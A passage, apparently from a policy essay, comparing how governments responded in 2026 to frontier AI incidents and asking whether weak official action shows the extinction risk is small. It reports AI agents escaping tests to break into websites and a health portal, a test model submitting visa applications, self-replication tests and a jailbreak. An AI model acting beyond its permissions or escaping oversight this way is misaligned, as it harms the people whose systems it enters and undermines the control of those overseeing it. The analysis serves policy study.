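Trump announced the task force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton is a long-time Wall Street lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in the technology industry. His three vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

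Its members include Vice President JD Vance, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Bessent. Sacks, whose objections reportedly helped to delay the June order, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. They have enough authority to act quickly in an emergency, but few are known for technical knowledge of AI, so much will depend on the experts they consult.

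Some members also have other roles that could conflict with the task force's work. Ferguson's agency is investigating the companies whose leadership in AI the task force is meant to preserve. Michael is building a system for laboratories to report incidents, but Anthropic may hesitate to report its failures to him because he led the Pentagon's talks with the company and wrote the memo that treated it as a potential saboteur.

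#### Being first

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal why he puts American leadership first: "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*).

The argument for staying ahead in AI makes sense when the danger is a rival's weapons or spies. But the break-ins of 2026 came from tests at leading American companies, so the country's lead exposed it to the danger early. Leading might still help if American developers used what they learned to make later models safer and shared it with others.

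#### The charter

Under its charter, the task force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biological threats. It will review how companies report break-ins and other incidents, and recommend how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will also consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report must cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

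Officials told The Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main means of managing risks. Clayton expects mechanisms to develop "in dialogue", and he has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks worked out models of risk together. But financial regulators can punish a bank that ignores them, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, though the task force can continue after that or hand its functions to a government agency.

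At the same meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject lets the advisers examine loss of control. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

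#### Reporting incidents

That week the task force's leaders also dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They warned the industry that neither "a failure to take responsibility" nor delayed notification would be tolerated. Michael's reporting system is supposed to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

On 12 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already protected companies that shared information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December.

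Early reporting would help with both misuse and loss of control, because a small incident at one laboratory can reveal a problem that others share. Its value depends on companies telling the truth about events that only they can see. A threat not to tolerate delay means little until companies know what they must report, by when, and the penalty for not reporting. Kupor has said that the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done their work, but the task force has not yet explained how officials would check.

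Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies' conduct.

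### The Justice Department

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had set up in a memo of 13 October. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which crimes to pursue first and write guidance for prosecutors, according to the National Law Review. The FBI and the department's National Security Division each have a representative on it.

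Blanche's memo is mainly about misuse. He wants to protect American leadership in AI from hostile states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or otherwise break the law. In MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*, he promises to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to enter computers illegally. This is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions. American hacking laws generally require intent, and it may be hard to prove that a company intended an attack by agents that had escaped from a test. Prosecutors could more easily act against a company that hid evidence or lied to investigators.

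Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, wants to go beyond punishing hackers. He says the Justice Department will press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave and to report risks routinely, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors could give voluntary standards some legal weight if they punish companies more severely for poor safeguards.

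The task force could also delay investigations. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges or settle a case involving AI. The National Law Review warns that this tends to slow cases and gives companies' lawyers another place to argue for leniency. Blanche says the process should not cause delays, and prosecutors can skip it when there is an imminent threat to public safety.

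### Delays and the threats addressed

The administration's responses to the main events were:

| Event in 2026 | Main response | Delay | Threats addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | CAISI agreements, 5 May; executive order, 2 June | About one month; about two months | Mainly misuse |
| Discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Export directive, 12 June | Days | Misuse, especially by foreigners |
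| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Accord, 29 September; Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 11 weeks; 12 weeks | Loss of control, misuse and rivalry |
| Anthropic's first disclosure, 30 July | The Accord and the Force | About two months | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra rated "Critical", 1 September | No public order | None to measure | Unclear |
| Disclosure that agents had probed government websites, late September | The Accord and the Force | Less than two weeks | The same as for Hugging Face |

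The delays are only a rough guide to how seriously officials took each event. Officials can respond to several events with one measure, and Trump had already announced his plan for a task force before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. Officials also had less to do in July than in June, because OpenAI contained its agents itself, whereas Fable 5 was a product that customers were already using and the government could block.

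The administration treated the two dangers very differently. It issued a binding order over a way people could misuse Fable 5, although Anthropic said that other models could do the same things. An attack by hundreds of agents acting without permission led to promises with deadlines months away. Officials knew how to keep a dangerous product from foreigners and had a law they could stretch to do it, but they had no established procedure for a company whose own systems had disobeyed it.

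Rivalry with China mainly limited the response. Trump and Kupor cited competition as a reason not to slow down, and Clayton described leadership as a form of protection. Theft received less attention in the new measures, although Trump listed protecting American inventions among the June order's aims and Blanche wants to safeguard AI technology from hostile states.

By December official policy addressed loss of control, through the Accord's alignment checks and the study of model control. None of these measures required a company to show that it could control a model before training a more powerful one. Only the June directive resembles the exceptional measures that securitization theory describes. Lutnick justified it by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, without claiming that humanity was in danger.

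## How have Britain, China, Europe and Australia responded?

Washington put an intelligence chief in charge of coordinating AI policy. Elsewhere, quite different parts of government handle AI. In Britain, scientists in a civilian department test it. In China, the internet regulator decides which chatbots the public may use, and in the European Union, the officials who police the single market enforce the AI rules. Australia encountered frontier AI when an AI system intruded into a health portal. British, Chinese and European officials have all named loss of control as a danger, but they have very different powers to address it.

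### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the science and technology department, but it has had links with the intelligence services from the start. The taskforce's advisers included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, as well as researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

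At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

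All the dangers Kyle stressed were forms of misuse, yet the institute's staff kept working on loss of control. For example, they test whether a model can carry out the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. In December 2025 they reported that models' success rate on simplified versions of these tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A real escape would be harder. Still, MI5 would need this kind of evidence to prepare for AI systems that evade human control, as its head suggested in 2025 that it should.

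The institute depends on companies for access to their models. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. The institute has since examined unreleased models from several American laboratories. A company that sees the testers as free expert help may show them more than it would show a regulator, but it can also decide how long they have to test and which version of the model they see.

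If the institute finds something alarming in a model, it can tell the developer and ministers but cannot block the release. Ministers can stop the takeover of an AI company on security grounds under a 2021 investment law, but that law does not cover the launch of a dangerous model. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill.

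Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. In July 2026 the institute's tests led AI agents to take unapproved actions on the live internet. A government laboratory may have better motives than a company racing to launch a product, but it has the same difficulty containing the agents it tests. So a state that took over the testing or development of frontier models would also have to prove that its own precautions worked.

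### China's warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have described loss of control in stark terms. In September 2024 a national standards committee for cybersecurity published a framework for governing AI safety. Its list of future risks included AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from people. A second edition came out a year later under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and recommended emergency measures for halting a system.

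In February 2025, China's Communist Party leadership and its cabinet, the State Council, issued a new general plan for national emergencies that covers AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

These documents show that the idea is acceptable at the top of the Chinese state, which campaigners cannot say of some Western governments. But the framework is guidance, and an emergency plan is mostly an instruction to officials to be ready. Neither requires a company to prove that it can control a model before training a bigger one.

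China's binding rules are stricter, but they mainly address what AI models say rather than extinction risk. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator first. This gives officials a routine way to keep a product off the market, which British officials lack. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, many of them political. A model could pass the assessment and still be very good at deceiving its operators.

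Responsibility is also split among several agencies. The internet regulator handles registration, other ministries deal with science and industry, and the Ministry of State Security has issued its own warning about corrupted training data. In 2025 several Chinese research institutions formed an association to represent the country in international work on AI safety, but it is a network, not a single testing body like UK AISI. Chinese regulators are not known to have held back a model because they feared losing control of it. They publish little about their decisions, so they may have done this without announcing it. The public evidence of serious action on loss of control still consists mostly of written documents.

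### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern about frontier models into law. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold President Biden had set for reporting. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

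These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. Its AI Office can demand documents and examine models directly. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. When the US commerce secretary wanted Fable 5 off the market in June, he had to rely on a broad reading of an export law. In a similar case the Commission could now use a power written for that purpose, though it would take longer.

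The scheme explicitly covers loss of control. A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 lists it as one of four risks that developers must always examine, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but still has to obey the Act. Signatories promise to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the code includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's computers.

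The EU AI Act is regulation rather than the security response that some writers expect. The Commission did not declare an emergency, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and the Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. Yet the Act gives officials more legal power over a dangerous commercial model than the White House Accord does, and it covers loss of control directly.

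The Act has two serious weaknesses against an extinction-level threat. First, it excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the break-ins of 2026 came from tests. The exclusion is not complete, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. Its exact scope is therefore open to legal dispute. Second, the Commission can bar a model from the European market, but an American company could go on running it in America, and a ban would not keep out an AI system that had escaped from its makers.

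### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, the same month as the Five Eyes warning about AI and hacking, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only after a delay, and a parliamentary hearing later examined the case. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the portal among the websites that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked.

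The harm was far smaller than anything in the arguments about extinction, but the case shows a gap in how governments learn of such events. Australia's data-breach law requires the organization that holds the personal information to report a breach, which works when that organization is likely to notice the intrusion first. In this case, a company across the Pacific, whose agent got in, had the best records of what the agent had done.

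Australia had few other tools. In December 2025 its government had dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and decided to rely mostly on existing laws. It was also setting up an AI safety institute, which can study models but cannot force a foreign developer to disclose an incident. The hearing let members of parliament ask questions in public, which is useful after the event, but a duty on developers to report within days, like the one in Europe's code of practice, would have been more useful.

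### Do governments mean the same thing by AI safety?

Britain tests agents, China screens chatbots and the EU checks developers' paperwork, all in the name of safety. Guo and Zhang, who compared American, European and Chinese policy texts, argue that the three jurisdictions use the same words but differ in what they govern, not only in their methods.

They turned each set of documents (laws, executive orders and strategy papers) into a network of terms. They treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms, linked terms that occurred within 15 words of each other, and removed links that were too weak to mean much. They then measured how many other terms each term was linked to, how strongly it was tied to other well-connected terms, and which words appeared near "safety" more often than expected by chance.

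In the European texts, "high risk" had the most links, connecting to about 37% of the other terms, and the most influential terms concerned procedures such as conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules. In the American texts, "risk" had the most links, "AI" and "right" tied for second, and the most influential terms concerned fields where people use AI, such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had the most links, and the most influential terms concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments fail to coordinate because they lack a shared object to regulate, not because their values differ.

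The Chinese result fits the registration rules, which concentrate on content. The other results need more caution. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese text will tie the word to more subjects than an English text that uses two words. The researchers also kept some links to "AI" and "safety" that their statistical filter would have removed, which makes these terms look more central. In Europe, conformity assessment applies to products such as recruitment software or medical devices, not to general-purpose models as such. The study therefore describes AI policy as a whole much better than it describes policy on frontier AI, where European and Chinese officials have both written about loss of control in similar terms.

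### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI and warned that it could endanger everyone. The Council had discussed AI before, first in July 2023, but this time the heads of two leading developers described the risks of their own industry's products.

In securitization theory, this was a macrosecuritizing move before the right audience, because the great powers whose agreement Nathan Sears considered decisive all have permanent seats on the Security Council. But a briefing creates no obligations. The Council can impose binding measures on every country, but any permanent member can veto them, and the United States opposed global rules, so a binding resolution on frontier AI had little chance. The two governments that mattered most were also already talking to each other elsewhere.

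### The US–China incident channel

Trade negotiators from China and the United States held their first conversation about AI during their eighth round of talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report on a briefing by China's commerce ministry. The conversation came shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States, which began on the day of the briefing. The two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting led to no regular talks. This time the leaders agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

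The American and Chinese announcements used different terms for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term. The bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". The two governments still reached a deal, which is slight evidence against the idea that governments need to share a concept before they can cooperate.

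A shared concept will matter more when the United States and China decide what counts as an incident. In the Straits Times explainer, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American government's international broadcaster, VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into computers in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Had the Medicare case happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

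The strongest reason for having a channel is the risk of mistaken blame. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, China might take it for an attack by the US government, which would have trouble proving otherwise. A quick message could help if Washington knew what had happened. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. American officials were still working on national reporting standards in November. Australia, a close US ally, did not hear promptly about an agent in its own health portal, so China has reason to doubt that it would hear any sooner.

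Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, created the dialogue. The two men have bargained with each other before, and a link to trade gives both countries a reason to keep talking. But neither man's department tests AI models. Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety bodies.

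#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also called for care over its "bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Fox News reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations. It is unclear from these remarks what rules, if any, he would accept.

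The most concrete result was an agreement, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day, that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation", which is much narrower. A drone that picks its own target in a small clash would break the first version but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so it is unclear which version the leaders meant. By contrast, President Biden and Xi put in writing their 2024 understanding that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

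Even a clear promise on military AI would address only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It would keep a commander in charge of a weapon, but it would not affect a company in California or Hangzhou that trained a model it could not stop.

Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Mint reports that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which also leads the talks on shared dangers, wrote the rule. Bessent saw no conflict, telling CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

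Chan thinks the lead may even have made the talks possible, because a president who believes he is ahead is secure enough to approve them. That somewhat supports Jay Clayton's view that being first helps with safety. However, Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects the September agreement was close to the most the two countries could manage, since China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

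Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent had said he expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would be a start but would not oblige anyone to use them. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

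## Does the limited response show that the risk is small?

By December 2026 the US government had stretched an export law to block a product with weak safeguards, but had not required any company to show that it could control its models. Some people find this reassuring. They argue that intelligence agencies have secret information and a duty to warn of catastrophes, and would have done far more by now if they thought AI might kill everyone, so it probably won't.

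It is reasonable to judge a risk by how people who know more than you respond to it. A nervous passenger on a shaking aircraft relaxes if the cabin crew are still serving drinks. Security agencies also have a reason to exaggerate, because frightening threats bring them money and staff. In October 2002 the American agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which turned out to be false. If agencies that tend to exaggerate say little about extinction, that could be evidence that the risk is small.

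People seldom set this argument out in full, but its main premise is that governments would step in if the risk were serious. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government-led project to build superintelligence, supports that premise. He writes in the *IV. The Project* section of Situational Awareness that if a laboratory developed superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". He concludes that they will step in later, but a sceptic can accept the same premise and conclude from their absence that no risk warrants intervention.

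Three economists, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, published a similar argument about financial markets in 2023. If investors expected AI to bring either extinction or explosive growth soon, they would save less for the future, and interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither. Markets are better evidence than agencies in one respect, because an investor who spots a mistake in prices can make money from it, while an official who is right about an unpopular danger may only displease his superiors.

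Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, explain the inaction differently. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that nearly everyone in power imagines somebody else will solve the problem. If so, officials are calm because they are relying on one another, not because they have secret information that the risk is small.

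### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start with a 20% chance that the risk is serious. If it is not serious, suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing a response as limited as the real one. The disagreement then depends on the chance of such a limited response if the risk *is* serious.

Suppose the risk is serious in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds, and agencies respond weakly in 640 of the other 800. If agencies respond weakly to a serious risk 60% of the time, they do so in 120 of the 200. That makes 760 worlds with a weak response like ours, and the risk is serious in about 16% of them. If agencies respond weakly to a serious risk only 10% of the time, they do so in 20 of the 200, and the chance that the risk is serious falls to about 3%.

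| Chance of a weak response if the risk is serious (invented) | Chance that the risk is serious, after seeing a weak response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |

In the third row, the limited response is equally likely whether the risk is large or small, so it isn't evidence either way. In the last row, it is slight evidence that the risk is large. That could happen if AI's enormous power both makes it dangerous and makes governments more eager to race for it.

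To respond strongly, agencies have to notice the danger and then act on it, so the chance of a strong response is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of acting once they have noticed. If those chances were 70% and 60%, agencies would respond strongly only 42% of the time. Both would have to be about 95% for the sceptic's best case, in which agencies respond weakly only 10% of the time.

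### Do the agencies know more than the companies?

Governments certainly know more than the public on some subjects. Spies can find out what Chinese laboratories are building, and weapons scientists know which steps in making a bomb or a pathogen are hard. This secret knowledge could justify calm about a rival's progress or some kinds of misuse.

Loss of control is different because the best evidence about it comes from training and testing models, most of which is done by companies. The government often learned of the 2026 break-ins weeks or months later. In the December 2026 cryptography case, the companies made the discoveries and the agencies then examined them. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is no hidden test result that could show whether people can control one.

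Insiders with good access to the models, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, are not obviously calmer than officials. Anthropic's staff keep building the models, which a sceptic could call odd behaviour for people who fear extinction. Jacob Coxon says they carry on because they expect a competitor to overtake them. If he is right, officials could be carrying on for the same reason.

The cryptography case also gives the sceptic some evidence, because it shows that officials can act on a danger from AI before it does visible harm. The agencies publicly confirmed the problem before any known disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly AI newsletter that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to stronger encryption (Zvi, in *AI #197*). The officials already had a replacement for the old codes, which helped.

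### How warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which parts of the harbour. In late November Washington warned its commanders in the Pacific that war could be days away. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching, and an officer assumed they were American bombers due from California.

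Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with the research organization RAND, did not think the Americans had lacked information. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the clues that point elsewhere or to nothing. The noise included reports suggesting that Japan would attack South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. The Army's commander in Hawaii was worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. Secrecy made the signals harder to recognize, because very few people could see the decoded messages and hardly anyone compared them all.

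In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* described another weekly rise in computer failures. Most came with assurances that nobody had been attacked, and with explanations such as AI use overloading a system or a hurried security update crashing it. Many of these explanations may be true. But with so many failures, an official looking for an AI system acting by itself might well mistake its actions for an overload, a bad update, or the work of ordinary criminals or foreign spies.

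We can't judge from Pearl Harbor how often warnings fail, because Wohlstetter chose it as a famous failure. In 1962, by contrast, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in time for President Kennedy to act. Wohlstetter also pointed out that hindsight makes signals look clearer than they were. Still, in both 1941 and 1962, intelligence agencies were watching a known enemy with known weapons. An AI system that escaped its makers would be harder to recognize than either threat.

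### The state of American intelligence in 2026

The American agencies have also had trouble combining their information. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government slowed during Trump's second term and sometimes stopped. The Reuters article draws on interviews with eight current and former officials and others briefed on the matter.

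The quarrel was mainly between the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the agencies work together. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* traces it to a task force that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, set up in April 2025. The CIA complained that the task force bypassed the rules on sharing and declassifying secrets, and Gabbard's officials complained that the CIA withheld intelligence from it.

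The CIA then stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of all 18 intelligence agencies. The council's work slowed, and according to Banco and Landay it produced nothing focused on the war with Iran. This matters for AI because the evidence is scattered among agencies with very different jobs, and someone has to combine it.

Other channels broke down too. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* reports that the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025 in a dispute over an investigation. The writer Tim Weiner said in NPR's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that foreign intelligence services were much less ready to help than they had been after 2001. The CIA has only about 20,000 people and cannot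 cover the world without those services' help.

Analysts' fear may do more damage than slow paperwork. Three of the officials who spoke to Reuters said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, though the officials did not say on which subjects. A former CIA briefer says in Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence* that in 2025 senior officers were publicly removed from their jobs and others lost their security clearances for dissent. The president has said that he is the only guardrail AI needs, so an analyst who believed that American companies might lose control of their models would have to tell him something he did not want to hear.

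The agencies dispute much of this. The CIA says it participates fully in the council's work, and Gabbard's old office says the number of assessments is close to its historical level. Officials also say Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has restored some briefings and values the council more than Gabbard did.

The quarrel can explain only some of the agencies' silence about extinction from AI. Banco and Landay's report is about Iran and other threats, and it does not mention AI. The troubles also began in 2025, and the agencies had not publicly warned of extinction from AI before then. The quarrel makes their silence in 2026 weaker evidence about the size of the risk, but their silence in 2023 must have another explanation.

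### Why officials might not act on a serious risk

Officials cite competition with China as their reason for not slowing AI development. A government that thought AI might kill everyone could still continue if it believed China would build the same thing with less care. It would then behave like a government that thought the risk was small but cared about competing with China, so we can't infer from Washington's actions so far which view it holds.

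Dependence on the companies could have a similar effect, since the Pentagon now uses their models too widely to want a halt. But nobody has shown that this held officials back, and the Pentagon was willing to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Having several suppliers makes it easy to punish one of them, but no easier to halt them all. The companies also depend on the government and, in Engadget's view, still need Trump if they are to keep winning enormous contracts.

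Many politicians don't believe in the danger. In March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. In 2026 the treasury secretary called the industry's warnings alarmist. The sceptic's argument is strongest here, because officials may have looked at the evidence and found it thin, as many experts have. But in that case the support for the sceptic's view comes from the experts' arguments, and somebody who has already taken those into account should not count the officials' agreement as fresh evidence.

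People also take other people's calm as a sign that there is no danger. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* used the experiment to explain why people who are uneasy about AI do nothing until others do. Legislators may be reassured when agencies raise no alarm, while the agencies take their priorities from politicians who aren't worried. Intelligence analysts differ from the people in the experiment because their job is to look for threats, but they need permission to spend much time on AI risk.

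Finally, human extinction has no precedent. Agencies estimate threats from what adversaries have done before and what they can do now. Outsiders can judge roughly how well agencies recognize surprise attacks and terrorist plots from their past record, but no government has ever had to recognize an approaching extinction. In the closest cases, which are nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change, states responded slowly or made the danger worse at least as often as they reduced it.

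The chance of a weak response to a serious risk is therefore much closer to 60% than to 10%. The sceptic's 10% would require agencies that almost never miss such a danger and almost always act on it, and neither the history nor the reports from 2026 show agencies like that. But the figure should not be much higher than 60% either, because the directive against Fable 5 shows that the US government can act within days when a danger is familiar and it already has a suitable tool. On these numbers, the limited response is a reason to worry slightly less about extinction, but the technical evidence is a better guide to the size of the risk.

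The same caution applies to taking the new White House task force as proof that the government is secretly alarmed. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, its job includes plans for "responding to SI-enabled threats", a phrase that fits people who use AI as a weapon better than it fits an AI system that nobody controls.

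### Could there be a secret response?

The response may look weak only because the important part of it is secret. If so, the sceptic's premise that the response is weak would be false.

The idea is not absurd. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and, as Situational Awareness notes, even from the vice president. It did not acknowledge the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, until 1992, 31 years after the office was founded. The government also says that some of its work on AI is secret, including the NSA's tests and the procedure for reviewing new models.

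Believers can explain away any evidence against the claim. They can say that officials who seem surprised by a break-in are pretending, or that no document has turned up because the secrecy is working. The claim can be tested only if it is about something that would leave traces.

A secret project to build superintelligence would leave many traces. The AI industry's capital spending is many times the American intelligence budget, which is a little over $100 billion a year. A rival effort would need enormous numbers of chips, as much electricity as several power stations produce, and hundreds of researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin about it. AI researchers as a whole have not stopped publishing in this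 way, although companies now keep many of their methods secret.

A small secret effort is much more plausible. A few dozen analysts could be studying loss of control, or the military could have a plan for cutting power to a data centre, without outsiders knowing. It would be surprising if the military had no such plan. But an effort of that size would not change much, and if one existed, the government still learned about the break-ins late.

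Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that there was "no crack team coming to handle this", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He thought that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen.

### Scoring Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner gave dates for many of his predictions in June 2024, so it is possible to check some of them.

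| Forecast | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking advances in AI | 2025 or 2026 | Came true |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | None | Largely came true, without a disaster |
| China obtains key secrets from American laboratories | By June 2026 | Claimed, but not shown in public |
| A sombre mood in Washington | Around 2026 or 2027 | Mixed, and still open |
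| A government-led project, with merged laboratories and a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign, and still open |
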